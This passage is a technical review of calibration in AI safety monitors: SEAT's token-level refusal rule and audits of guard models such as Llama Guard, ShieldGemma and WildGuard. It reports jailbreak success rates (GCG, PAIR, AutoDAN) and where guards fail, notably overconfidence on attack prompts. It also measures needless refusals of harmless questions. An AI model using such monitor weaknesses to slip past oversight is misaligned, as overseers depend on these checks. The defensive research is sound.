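Developers who have no labelled outcomes often choose the sharpness by hand. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* for SEAT, a defence meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests, including those worded to get around its safety training. Before the model writes each token, SEAT estimates how risky the likely next tokens are, and it refuses if a running average of these estimates gets too high. Averaging is meant to prevent needless refusals. In the paper's opening example, a user asks how to kill a process in Linux, and a monitor that judges each token separately refuses at the word "kill".

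### Where the token scores come from

An ordinary safety scorer returns one number for each text, so comparing 20 candidates for the next token takes 20 runs. SEAT needs only one run because it uses a reward model from *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) that scores every possible next token at once, given the text so far. A higher raw score, r, means a safer token.

To train it, Qiu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta, on a large set of conversations and recorded its score after each token, collecting about four million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of the guard to predict, for each opening of a conversation, the score the guard would give once the next token was added. The training loss was the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. The guard's scores ran from −10 to +10, and most predictions were within 1 point of the actual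 score.

The reward model copies another model's scores, so it shares their zero point, their spread and any miscalibration. The guard's scores fall on both sides of zero, which suggests that they are the log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe". If so, a kappa of 1 would return the guard's own probability, and SEAT's kappa of 0.8 would lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.85. Hu's fitted sharpnesses were much lower, at most 0.37, but they were for different models.

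The reward model has two limits that matter for SEAT. Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never occur in the training conversations, so their predicted scores are arbitrary. Qiu and colleagues set these scores to minus infinity so that their own search never chooses them. If SEAT keeps this rule, the sigmoid gives each of these tokens a risk of 1 at any kappa, and a harmless answer in another language could look dangerous. The reward model also works only with language models that split text into the same tokens as it does. Llama Guard 3 shares its tokens with the Llama 3 family, but Tan and colleagues ran their main tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, which use an older and smaller vocabulary. They don't explain how they matched the two vocabularies.

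### From token scores to a refusal

SEAT writes four answers to the same prompt in parallel, called branches. In each branch, every step goes as follows:

1. The language model gives each possible next token a probability, p. SEAT keeps the most probable ones, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to at least 0.8.
2. The reward model gives each of these candidates a score, and SEAT converts it to a safety probability, s = sigmoid(kappa × r), with kappa = 0.8 and no offset.
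3. Each candidate's unsafe mass is p × (1 − s). The sum over the candidates is the step risk, U.
4. SEAT updates a moving average of the step risk, R, which starts at zero: new R = 0.8 × old R + 0.2 × U. The 0.8 here is the memory.
5. SEAT computes a combined safety score, S = 0.8 × exp(−g × R) + 0.2 × exp(−0.3 × z). Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the branch's R lies above the mean of the four branches, and g is a factor that sets how fast safety falls as risk rises.
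6. If S is below the cutoff of 0.75 in all four branches, SEAT refuses. Otherwise every branch adds a token and continues. At the end SEAT returns the branch with the highest S.

If s were calibrated, U would be close to the chance that the next token is unsafe, but slightly too low because SEAT assigns no risk to the less probable tokens it leaves out. U therefore cannot exceed the candidates' total probability, which is between 0.8 and 1.

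Kappa affects the risk estimate but not the ranking of the candidates. In the paper's text, a branch samples its next token from the language model's probabilities, but in the pseudocode it takes the candidate with the highest s. The pseudocode must be incomplete, since four branches that start from the same prompt and always take the safest candidate would all write the same answer. Even with sampling, the branches have identical risks at the first step, so z is zero divided by zero and the code must handle that case separately.

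Tan and colleagues list their settings in an appendix. The last column shows the range they tried in experiments on Vicuna.

| Setting | Value | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, kappa | 0.8 | none |
| Memory | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Total probability of the candidates | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Number of branches | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Relative-risk factor (multiplies z) | 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Cutoff on S | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
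| Absolute-risk factor, g | not listed | none |

The missing value of g strongly affects when SEAT refuses. The branch with the lowest R always has the highest S, so SEAT refuses only when that branch falls below the cutoff. Among four branches that are not all equal, the lowest R is between 0.58 and 1.73 standard deviations below the mean. Solving S < 0.75 for these two extremes shows that SEAT refuses once g × R passes a threshold between 0.45 and 0.66. If g is 1, the threshold for R is in the same range. If g is 0.5, it is between 0.89 and 1.32, which R will rarely or never pass because it cannot exceed 1. If g is 2, it is between 0.22 and 0.33. Anyone reproducing SEAT could look for the value of g in the code that Tan and colleagues released.

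### One step at several values of kappa

The paper's overview diagram shows a model about to begin its answer to a harmful request. The most probable next token has a probability of 0.70 and a score of −2.2, and another has a probability of 0.12 and a score of −0.5. Their combined probability of 0.82 is enough to fill the candidate set. The token "Sorry" has a score of +3.7, but SEAT leaves it out because its probability is only a few percent.

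At kappa = 0.8, the first token has a risk of 1 − sigmoid(−1.76), or 0.853, and the second a risk of 1 − sigmoid(−0.4), or 0.599. The step risk is

U = 0.70 × 0.853 + 0.12 × 0.599 = 0.597 + 0.072 = 0.67.

The next table repeats this for other values of kappa. Its fifth column gives the step risk of a safe counterpart, with the same probabilities but scores of +2.2 and +0.5. The last column shows when SEAT would refuse if every step were like the first. If g is 1 and the safest branch is one standard deviation below the mean, as assumed here, SEAT refuses once R passes 0.51.

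| kappa | Risk of first token | Risk of second token | U | U with positive scores | Refusal at token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 5 |
| very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 5 |

With a kappa near zero, every token has a risk of one half, and U is half the candidates' total probability whatever their scores. With a very large kappa, U is the total probability of the candidates with negative scores. Between these limits, a larger kappa widens the gap between the two cases and makes the refusal happen earlier. At kappa = 0.2 (not in the table), U is 0.49, so SEAT would let the model finish its answer, however long it became. The delay at the other settings comes from the moving average, which starts at zero and reaches only 67% of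 U after five steps with the same U.

A larger kappa also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the guard would give a token a score of 0 and the reward model's prediction is off by 1 in either direction. The token's risk is then 0.31 or 0.69 at kappa = 0.8, and 0.12 or 0.88 at kappa = 2. The best kappa depends on how often such errors occur near zero, which an analyst can learn only from data. Because U is a sum of sigmoids, moving the cutoff cannot fully make up for a badly chosen kappa.

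Tan and colleagues measured U on 200 harmful prompts and 200 neutral ones. The mean was 0.72 for the harmful prompts and 0.43 for the neutral ones. The neutral prompt had the higher risk in 37% of the steps they compared, and averaging over steps reduced this to 10%. The scores do contain information about harm, and averaging makes it easier to use. But 0.43 is far too high as a probability of harm for harmless prompts. SEAT would compute about the same value if every score were zero, since half of a total probability between 0.8 and 1 is 0.4 to 0.5. It would need an offset to lower the risk of such tokens, and it doesn't have one.

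### Attack success and needless refusals

Tan and colleagues tested SEAT against prompts from four published attack methods (GCG, PAIR, DeepInception and AutoDAN). The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that still get an unsafe answer. They measured the false positive rate on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless questions that look dangerous. They compared SEAT with eight other defences. The table gives percentages for SEAT, for SafeDecoding, which also blocked nearly all attacks, and for SCANS, which had the next-lowest false positive rates.

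| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, SEAT | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 |
| Vicuna, SCANS | 52 | 68 | 74 | 70 | 6 | 46 |
| Llama 2, SEAT | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| Llama 2, SafeDecoding | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| Llama 2, SCANS | 28 | 34 | 42 | 26 | 18 | 60 |

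SEAT is the only one of the three that keeps both kinds of error low. However, the attack success rates were measured with Llama Guard 3 1B, the same model whose scores SEAT's reward model was trained to reproduce. SEAT steers away from answers that this guard scores as unsafe, so the guard would flag few of SEAT's answers even if its scores were inaccurate. Two other judges support the result. Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, rated SEAT's answers between 1.0 and 1.6 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, gave them average toxicity scores between 0.04 and 0.15, compared with 0.24 to 0.48 for the undefended models.

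The false positive rates count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" or "As an AI". A useful answer with a disclaimer can therefore count as a refusal, and an evasive answer without these phrases can be missed. The rates also mix refusals that SEAT triggers with refusals that the language model generates without SEAT's intervention. False positive rates for the undefended models would help to separate the two, but Tan and colleagues don't give them.

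The paper did test the cutoff thoroughly, trying six values on the original prompts and then repeating the test on two collections it had not used before: 100 attack prompts from ReNeLLM-Jailbreak and 300 harmless questions from OKTest. The paper labels the first two false positive columns with the names of attacks, but their values at the default cutoff match those for XSTest and OR-Bench, so the table here uses those names. Values are again percentages.

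| Cutoff on S | GCG success | PAIR success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | ReNeLLM success | OKTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 70 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 46 | 52 | 0 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 28 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 65 | 0 | 38 |

The results on the new collections are the best evidence that the chosen settings generalize beyond the original prompts. At a cutoff of 0.75, both error rates are still small, although with only 100 attack prompts, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The table also shows that the workable range is narrow. Increasing the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.80 raises false positives on XSTest from 3% to 25%, and lowering it to 0.70 raises GCG's success rate from 2% to 16%.

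A change in kappa could plausibly have effects of this size. Under the assumptions of the worked step, lowering the cutoff on S from 0.75 to 0.70 raises the R needed for SEAT to refuse from 0.51 to 0.62. Halving kappa from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered the step risk by the same amount, from 0.67 to 0.56. But a smaller kappa also raises the risk assigned to tokens with positive scores, so it would probably make false positives worse as well.

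The same settings also produce different error rates on different language models. On OR-Bench, false positives ranged from 6% for Vicuna-13B to 26% for the smaller Llama 2. On plain harmful requests from AdvBench, the rate of unsafe answers was 3% for Guanaco, 18% for Falcon and 23% for Dolphin. Part of this variation comes from the models themselves, but U also weights every score by the language model's probabilities. A kappa and a cutoff that suit one model may therefore need adjusting for another, even with the same reward model.

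### The evidence for 0.8

Tan and colleagues report no comparison of the safety probabilities with observed frequencies, and they don't fit kappa to outcomes, despite the word "calibrating" in the paper's title. Their sensitivity study varies the memory, the candidates' total probability, the number of branches and the relative-risk factor, but not kappa. The memory had the clearest effect, and a small one led to more false positives. Too few branches also led to more refusals. The other two factors made little difference.

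The study therefore doesn't show how close 0.8 is to the best value, or how much worse the results would be at 0.4 or 2. Kappa would be hard to fit directly because reviewers label whole answers, not individual tokens. An analyst could instead compute each answer's final R at several values of kappa, fit a Platt curve from R to the reviewers' labels at each value, and keep the kappa with the lowest log loss on fresh prompts.

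Tan and colleagues also removed parts of SEAT one at a time, leaving all other settings unchanged. Without the term that compares branches, false positives rose from 3% to 41% on XSTest and from 9% to 65% on OR-Bench. They conclude that the comparison is crucial for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. But removing the term also makes the rule stricter, which could also explain the increase. Even if the remaining term gets the full weight, SEAT then refuses once g × R passes 0.29, instead of 0.45 to 0.66. A fair test would choose a new cutoff for each reduced version. Leaving the language model's probabilities out of the risk raised attack success to between 12% and 26% and false positives to 15% and 28%. Since both errors rose, the cutoff alone is less likely to explain this result.

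One variant needs no hand-set sharpness. Tan and colleagues replaced the reward model with Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger guard model, and used its probability of harm directly in the risk calculation. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, this is the probability the guard assigns to the first token of its verdict. On Vicuna, attack success was 4% for GCG and 2% for PAIR, compared with 2% and 0% for the standard version. On Llama 2, it was 4% for both attacks, compared with 2% and 8%. The variant was much slower, taking 113 seconds per GCG prompt on Vicuna instead of 22. The similar attack success rates suggest that SEAT can block attacks without this conversion from score to probability. But the comparison includes no false positive rates, and a guard that overstates every risk would also have blocked the attacks. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of kappa, because the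 scorer and the conversion both changed.

### Testing the theorem

Tan and colleagues also give a theorem, according to which averaging over steps leads to a better guarantee than judging each step separately. (One of its symbols is a kappa that has nothing to do with the sharpness.) The theorem assumes that, whatever the model has written so far, the expected step risk is at most m₀ for harmless prompts and at least m₁ for harmful ones, with m₁ above m₀. It then considers a simpler monitor than SEAT, which refuses when the moving average, corrected for its start at zero, reaches a threshold in every branch. To keep false positives below a limit alpha over N monitored steps, the theorem prescribes

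threshold = m₀ + sqrt(2 × ln(N/alpha)/n).

Here n is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted steps whose average would vary as much as the moving average does. A monitor that checks each step separately has n = 1. A larger n allows a lower threshold because an average over more steps varies less around its expected value.

For a memory of m, the effective sample size approaches (1 + m)/(1 − m) as the text gets longer and never exceeds it. With SEAT's memory of 0.8, it is at most 9. The measured means give m₀ = 0.43 and m₁ = 0.72. These are the most favourable values possible, because the assumption has to hold at every step and not just on average. With a 5% limit on false positives and only one monitored step, the prescribed threshold is

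0.43 + sqrt(2 × ln(20)/9) = 0.43 + 0.82 = 1.25.

The average risk cannot exceed 1, so this monitor never refuses anything. It meets the limit on false positives but stops no attacks. Monitoring more steps raises the threshold further, to 1.73 for 100 steps.

The theorem's upper limit on attack success fails for the same reason. For four branches, the limit is 4 × exp(−n × (m₁ − threshold)²/2), and the proof requires a threshold below m₁. When the threshold is above m₁, the difference is negative, but squaring it removes the sign, so the formula still gives small numbers. For 100 steps, it gives a limit of 4%, although the monitor never refuses. For the monitor that judges single steps, it gives 0.6%, which reverses the order stated in the theorem.

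With one monitored step and a 5% limit on false positives, bringing the threshold below 0.72 would require an effective sample size of at least 72, which means a memory of about 0.97. With a memory of 0.8, the operator would have to accept a false positive limit of about 69%. The threshold is high partly because the proof uses a loose form of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. A sharper standard form, for quantities between 0 and 1, lowers the one-step threshold from 1.25 to 0.84. A monitor with that threshold could in principle refuse, but the mean risk of harmful prompts is still below 0.84, so the theorem would give no useful limit on attack success.

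## Guard models: probabilities from yes and no tokens

Llama Guard and most other guard models give their verdict as a word, such as "unsafe" or "yes". An operator can read the probabilities the model gives the two possible verdicts and combine them into one score. In this section, a higher score means a more harmful text.

### ShieldGemma's formula

Google's ShieldGemma judges a text against one safety rule at a time. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), the prompt contains the text and a rule, such as a ban on hate speech, asks whether the text violates the rule, and tells the model to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The operator doesn't need the written answer, only the log-likelihoods LL(Yes) and LL(No), which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives these two tokens. The formula is

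P(violation) = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + alpha)/(exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2 × alpha).

T is the temperature, and alpha is a smoothing constant that the paper describes as controlling the "uncertainty estimate". Suppose LL(Yes) is −0.1 and LL(No) is −2.4. The model then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.905 and "No" 0.091, and all other tokens together get less than 0.005.

| T | alpha | Calculation | P(violation) |
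|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.905/(0.905 + 0.091) | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.980/(0.980 + 0.619) | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.905 + 0.1)/(0.905 + 0.091 + 0.2) | 0.84 |

When alpha is 0, dividing top and bottom by exp(LL(Yes)/T) turns the formula into sigmoid((LL(Yes) − LL(No))/T). The raw score is then the difference between the two log-likelihoods, 2.3 in this example. The sharpness is 1/T, and there is no offset.

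Alpha also pulls the result towards 0.5, but unlike temperature, it limits how close the result can get to 0 or 1. At T = 1, the result is an average of the unsmoothed probability, weighted by the two tokens' combined probability, and 0.5, weighted by 2 × alpha. With alpha = 0.1, the result always stays between 0.083 and 0.917. With temperature alone, a score of 23 still gives 0.99 at T = 5.

The pull toward 0.5 is also stronger when the model gives much of its probability to other tokens. If "Yes" and "No" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, smoothing with alpha = 0.1 lowers the result from 0.90 to 0.83. If they have 0.09 and 0.01, the result falls from 0.90 to 0.63. This makes some sense, because a guard that gives 90% of its probability to other words is probably not answering the question. But alpha can therefore change which of two texts gets the higher score, which a temperature cannot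 do. Neither setting can move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

*ShieldGemma* used T = 1 and alpha = 0, which reduces the formula to plain normalisation, and gave no reason for the choice. Its experiments could not have shown whether another temperature was better, because they measured the F1 at the best possible cutoff and the area under the precision-recall curve, which both depend only on how the scores rank the texts. The sample code on Google's *shieldgemma-2b* page also uses these settings, since it applies a plain softmax to the scores of the two tokens. Its example output is 0.731, the sigmoid of 1. At T = 5, the same text would get 0.55.

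Google's *Model Page* describes the output as the probability that the next token would be "Yes" or "No", which is true by construction. Mozilla.ai calls the same number a "violation probability" in its documentation of the model, *ShieldGemma*. That is a claim about the text being checked, and only a comparison with labels can show whether it is accurate.

*ShieldGemma* bases its overall verdict on the highest probability across the harm types. Even if each probability were calibrated, the maximum would understate the risk of breaking at least one rule. With a risk of 0.3 under each of four independent rules, the maximum is 0.3, but the chance of at least one violation is 0.76. Harms often overlap (141 of the paper's test examples had more than one), so the true figure would usually be between 0.3 and 0.76.

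*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) uses the same formula for images. On its developers' test images, using the plain "Yes" or "No" instead of the best cutoffs lowered F1 by only 0.8%. A user who needs only verdicts on similar images would therefore gain little from the probabilities.

### Other ways to read the verdict

Some systems skip the normalisation. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the generated token's probability as the probability of harm if the token is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe". In the worked example, this gives 0.905 instead of 0.909. The difference is larger when other tokens have a substantial share of the probability. Suppose "safe" gets 0.45, "unsafe" gets 0.35 and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The guard's verdict is "safe", but this method gives a probability of harm of 0.55, compared with 0.44 after normalising.

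The operator also has to read the probabilities at the right position. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) normalises the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the first token and lets the user adjust the cutoff. Qwen3Guard's output starts with a text label instead of the verdict, but an operator can supply that label and read the probabilities at the next token. This makes an adjustable cutoff possible there too, although *OpenGuardrails* argues that the label rules it out. Hu similarly supplies the start of the answer to general-purpose models and then reads the probabilities of the two option letters.

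A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict is harder to calibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When allowed to flag only 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. This is probably because the written reasoning has already decided the verdict, so the token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning supports that verdict, not how likely the reasoning is to be right. A temperature cannot separate texts with identical scores. In the same study, a guard that output only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which one fitted temperature lowered to 1.5%.

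Reasoning doesn't always push scores to the extremes. Hu tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B. It made errors on 18.5% of items and had an ECE of 0.109. If all its scores had been 0 or 1, its ECE would have equalled its error rate, 0.185. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368.

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, estimates how probable a text would be if its label were "unsafe" and if it were "safe", instead of using the probabilities of verdict tokens. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the raw score, and a sigmoid with kappa = 1 and b = 0 turns it into a probability. This assumes that half of all texts are harmful, so an operator with a different share of harmful traffic would need the base-rate correction. LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard.

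### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) is the earlier of two broad audits. In it, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve sets of labelled prompts and answers. For each text, they normalised the probabilities of the two verdict tokens and took the probability of the chosen verdict as the guard's confidence. They then computed the ECE with 15 bins. The table gives the average ECE in percent, with the lowest and highest values in brackets, for seven sets of prompts and four sets of answers. It leaves out the twelfth set, which consists of attacks.

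| Guard | ECE on prompts | ECE on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 (12.2–34.7) | 23.2 (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 (8.0–50.5) | 26.1 (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 (8.2–59.4) | 19.4 (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 (15.1–52.5) |
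| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) |

Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and every average is above that. Most of the guards were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. Most of the three Llama Guards' mistakes were failures to flag harmful content. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.4% of the harmless prompts but missed 34.9% of the harmful ones. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would let many of the missed prompts through, because the guard labels them safe with high confidence.

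Liu and colleagues left out ShieldGemma because it checks only one rule per run. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) included it and found that both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard tended to be overconfident, and that a fitted temperature lowered their ECE.

Prompts rewritten to get past safety training made calibration much worse. On a collection of such attacks from HarmBench, the six guards that can judge both prompts and answers had an average ECE of 51% on the prompts and 20% on the answers. WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attack prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the answers do. To test whether length was the cause, they split the prompts into three length groups. Calibration error was high in all three, although Llama Guard 3 had a lower error on the longest prompts (33%) than on the shortest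 (50%).

Calibration error also varied with the language model that wrote the answers. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. HarmBench-Mistral's ranged from 3.0% for Qwen to 30.1% for Solar. There were only 33 to 69 answers from each model, so chance explains part of these differences. In a further test, every guard had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's answers, because the attacks had failed against GPT-4 and its clear refusals were easy to classify.

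Another experiment shows that a guard may be estimating the probability of the wrong event. Liu and colleagues paired 100 safe and 100 harmful prompts with a blank answer, which is harmless whatever the prompt says. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after harmful ones. Its estimates depended largely on the prompt, although the task was to classify the answer. For a half-written answer, an operator may instead want the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, which *ProbGuard* (2026) aims to predict.

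### Contextual and batch calibration

Liu and colleagues tested two corrections that need no labelled texts. Contextual calibration runs the guard on an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. It divides each verdict's probability by the probability that the same verdict got on the blank input, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. On the log-odds scale this adds an offset:

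corrected log-odds of harm = log-odds of harm for the text − log-odds of harm for the blank input.

WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so its log-odds of harm are −5.3 and the correction adds 5.3 to every text's log-odds. This raises a 1% probability of harm to 67%. A blank message is harmless, so a guard should give it a low probability of harm, but the method assumes that a neutral input should get even odds.

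Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for classifying prompts, where it did better on average than temperature scaling for four of the six guards. However, two of their seven prompt sets contain only harmful items, and on those any shift towards flagging lowers the ECE. Contextual calibration lowered WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on these two sets, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where 69% of the items are safe. The table compares the average over all seven sets with the average over the four that contain both safe and harmful prompts and were not used to fit the temperature. The offsets follow from the probabilities that each guard gave when the input was a single space.

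| Guard | Offset towards harm | Seven sets, uncorrected | Seven sets, contextual | Four sets, uncorrected | Four sets, temperature | Four sets, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | +1.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | +4.5 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +2.3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 22.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | −0.9 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 14.9 |
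| Aegis Permissive | +0.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| WildGuard | +5.3 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 35.7 |

On the four mixed sets, contextual calibration clearly helps only Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive, which both receive small offsets. It makes the three guards with the largest offsets worse. Llama Guard 2's seven-set average improved because of the two sets with only harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3's improved because of those two sets and XSTest.

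Batch calibration estimates the bias from real texts instead of a blank one. It averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled texts and divides each verdict's probability by that verdict's average. This also adds a constant offset to the log-odds, which pushes the verdicts towards an even split between safe and harmful. Suppose 10% of traffic is harmful and the guard's average probability of harm is correctly 0.1. The correction adds log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to every text's log-odds, so it raises a correct risk of 0.1 to 0.5.

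Liu and colleagues used each whole test set as a batch. Aegis Permissive's ECE rose from 8.2% to 27.9% on ToxicChat, where 13% of the prompts are harmful, and WildGuard's rose from 6.3% to 30.6% on a set with only harmful prompts. They suggest that the uneven mix of labels probably causes such results.

### A temperature fitted on XSTest

Liu and colleagues did need labels for temperature scaling. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, then used that temperature on every other benchmark. They chose XSTest because it is small, and reused the temperature because some benchmarks had no separate data for fitting. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately misleading, so there was little reason to expect a temperature fitted on it to suit ordinary conversations.

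To see how much the choice mattered, they fitted new temperatures on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data. The table shows the resulting ECE, in percent, on the WildGuardMix test set.

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
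| Llama Guard, answers | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2, answers | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, answers | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

A hundred labels from the right source improved calibration more than 450 from another source, but the ECE on prompts stayed above 16%. A plausible reason is the guards' tendency to answer "safe", which a temperature cannot correct.

Changing the format of the text can harm calibration as much as changing its source. *UniGuard* tested guards on formats they had not been trained on, such as logs of an AI agent's actions, and every public guard had an ECE above 30 percentage points on at least one of them. It then trained a small guard on the same cases rewritten as prompts, answers, conversations and agent logs, penalising confidence that exceeded the average probability the guard gave to the correct label in the other versions of the case. It penalised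 underconfidence less, because a human reviewer can deal with it. On the new formats, the guard's average ECE was 35 points lower than before this training and its F1 was 45 points higher, so much of the improvement in ECE may come from fewer mistakes rather than better-judged confidence.

### Safety-Flag

Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests general-purpose language models as well as dedicated guards. It uses 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, about 1,400 in total, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The balance matters because a model that flags everything would get a perfect score on harmful items alone. Each model chooses between option A, which flags the content, and option B, which doesn't.

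Because the benchmarks define harm differently, Hu asked two commercial language models to relabel 150 items. The models' agreement with the benchmarks' labels, corrected for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the Aegis items, at 0.68 and 0.61, so some of the apparent errors on that benchmark may come from disputed labels.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the averages over these splits, along with the share of harmless items flagged (false alarms) and of harmful items not flagged (misses).

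| Model | False alarms | Misses | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

All six models were overconfident, and five of the six temperatures are above 5, the maximum Liu and colleagues allowed for their guards. Hu's results are also more favourable to temperature scaling than Liu and colleagues' results because Hu took the fitting and test items from the same seven benchmarks.

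The models also gave confidence ratings from 1 to 10. For all six models, these ratings were better calibrated than the uncorrected token probabilities. Their ECE ranged from 0.040 for OLMo to 0.189 for Llama. But the ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. They are useful when a provider hides the token probabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 mini, one of Hu's reference models.

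Hu compared the general-purpose models with four dedicated guards on six of the seven benchmarks. The other, Ethics, tests whether a model can judge if an action is immoral, which the guards were not built to do.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
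| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

The guards had fewer false alarms and lower calibration errors than the general-purpose average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful items. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four kinds of harm, so a confident "No" can be correct under those rules and still count as a miss here. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data related to the benchmarks that share their names. Excluding these overlaps, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still below the general-purpose average.

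Which model is best depends on how common harm is and how much a miss costs. Hu's cost formula is

cost = (1 − share harmful) × false alarm rate + share harmful × cost of a miss × miss rate,

where a false alarm costs 1. If 5% of items are harmful and a miss also costs 1, OLMo's cost is 0.12 and Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.18. If a miss costs 10, OLMo's rises to 0.36 and Qwen's only to 0.22. This comparison holds every model to a cutoff of 0.5, and a different cutoff for each could change the order.

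### Correcting a bias towards flagging

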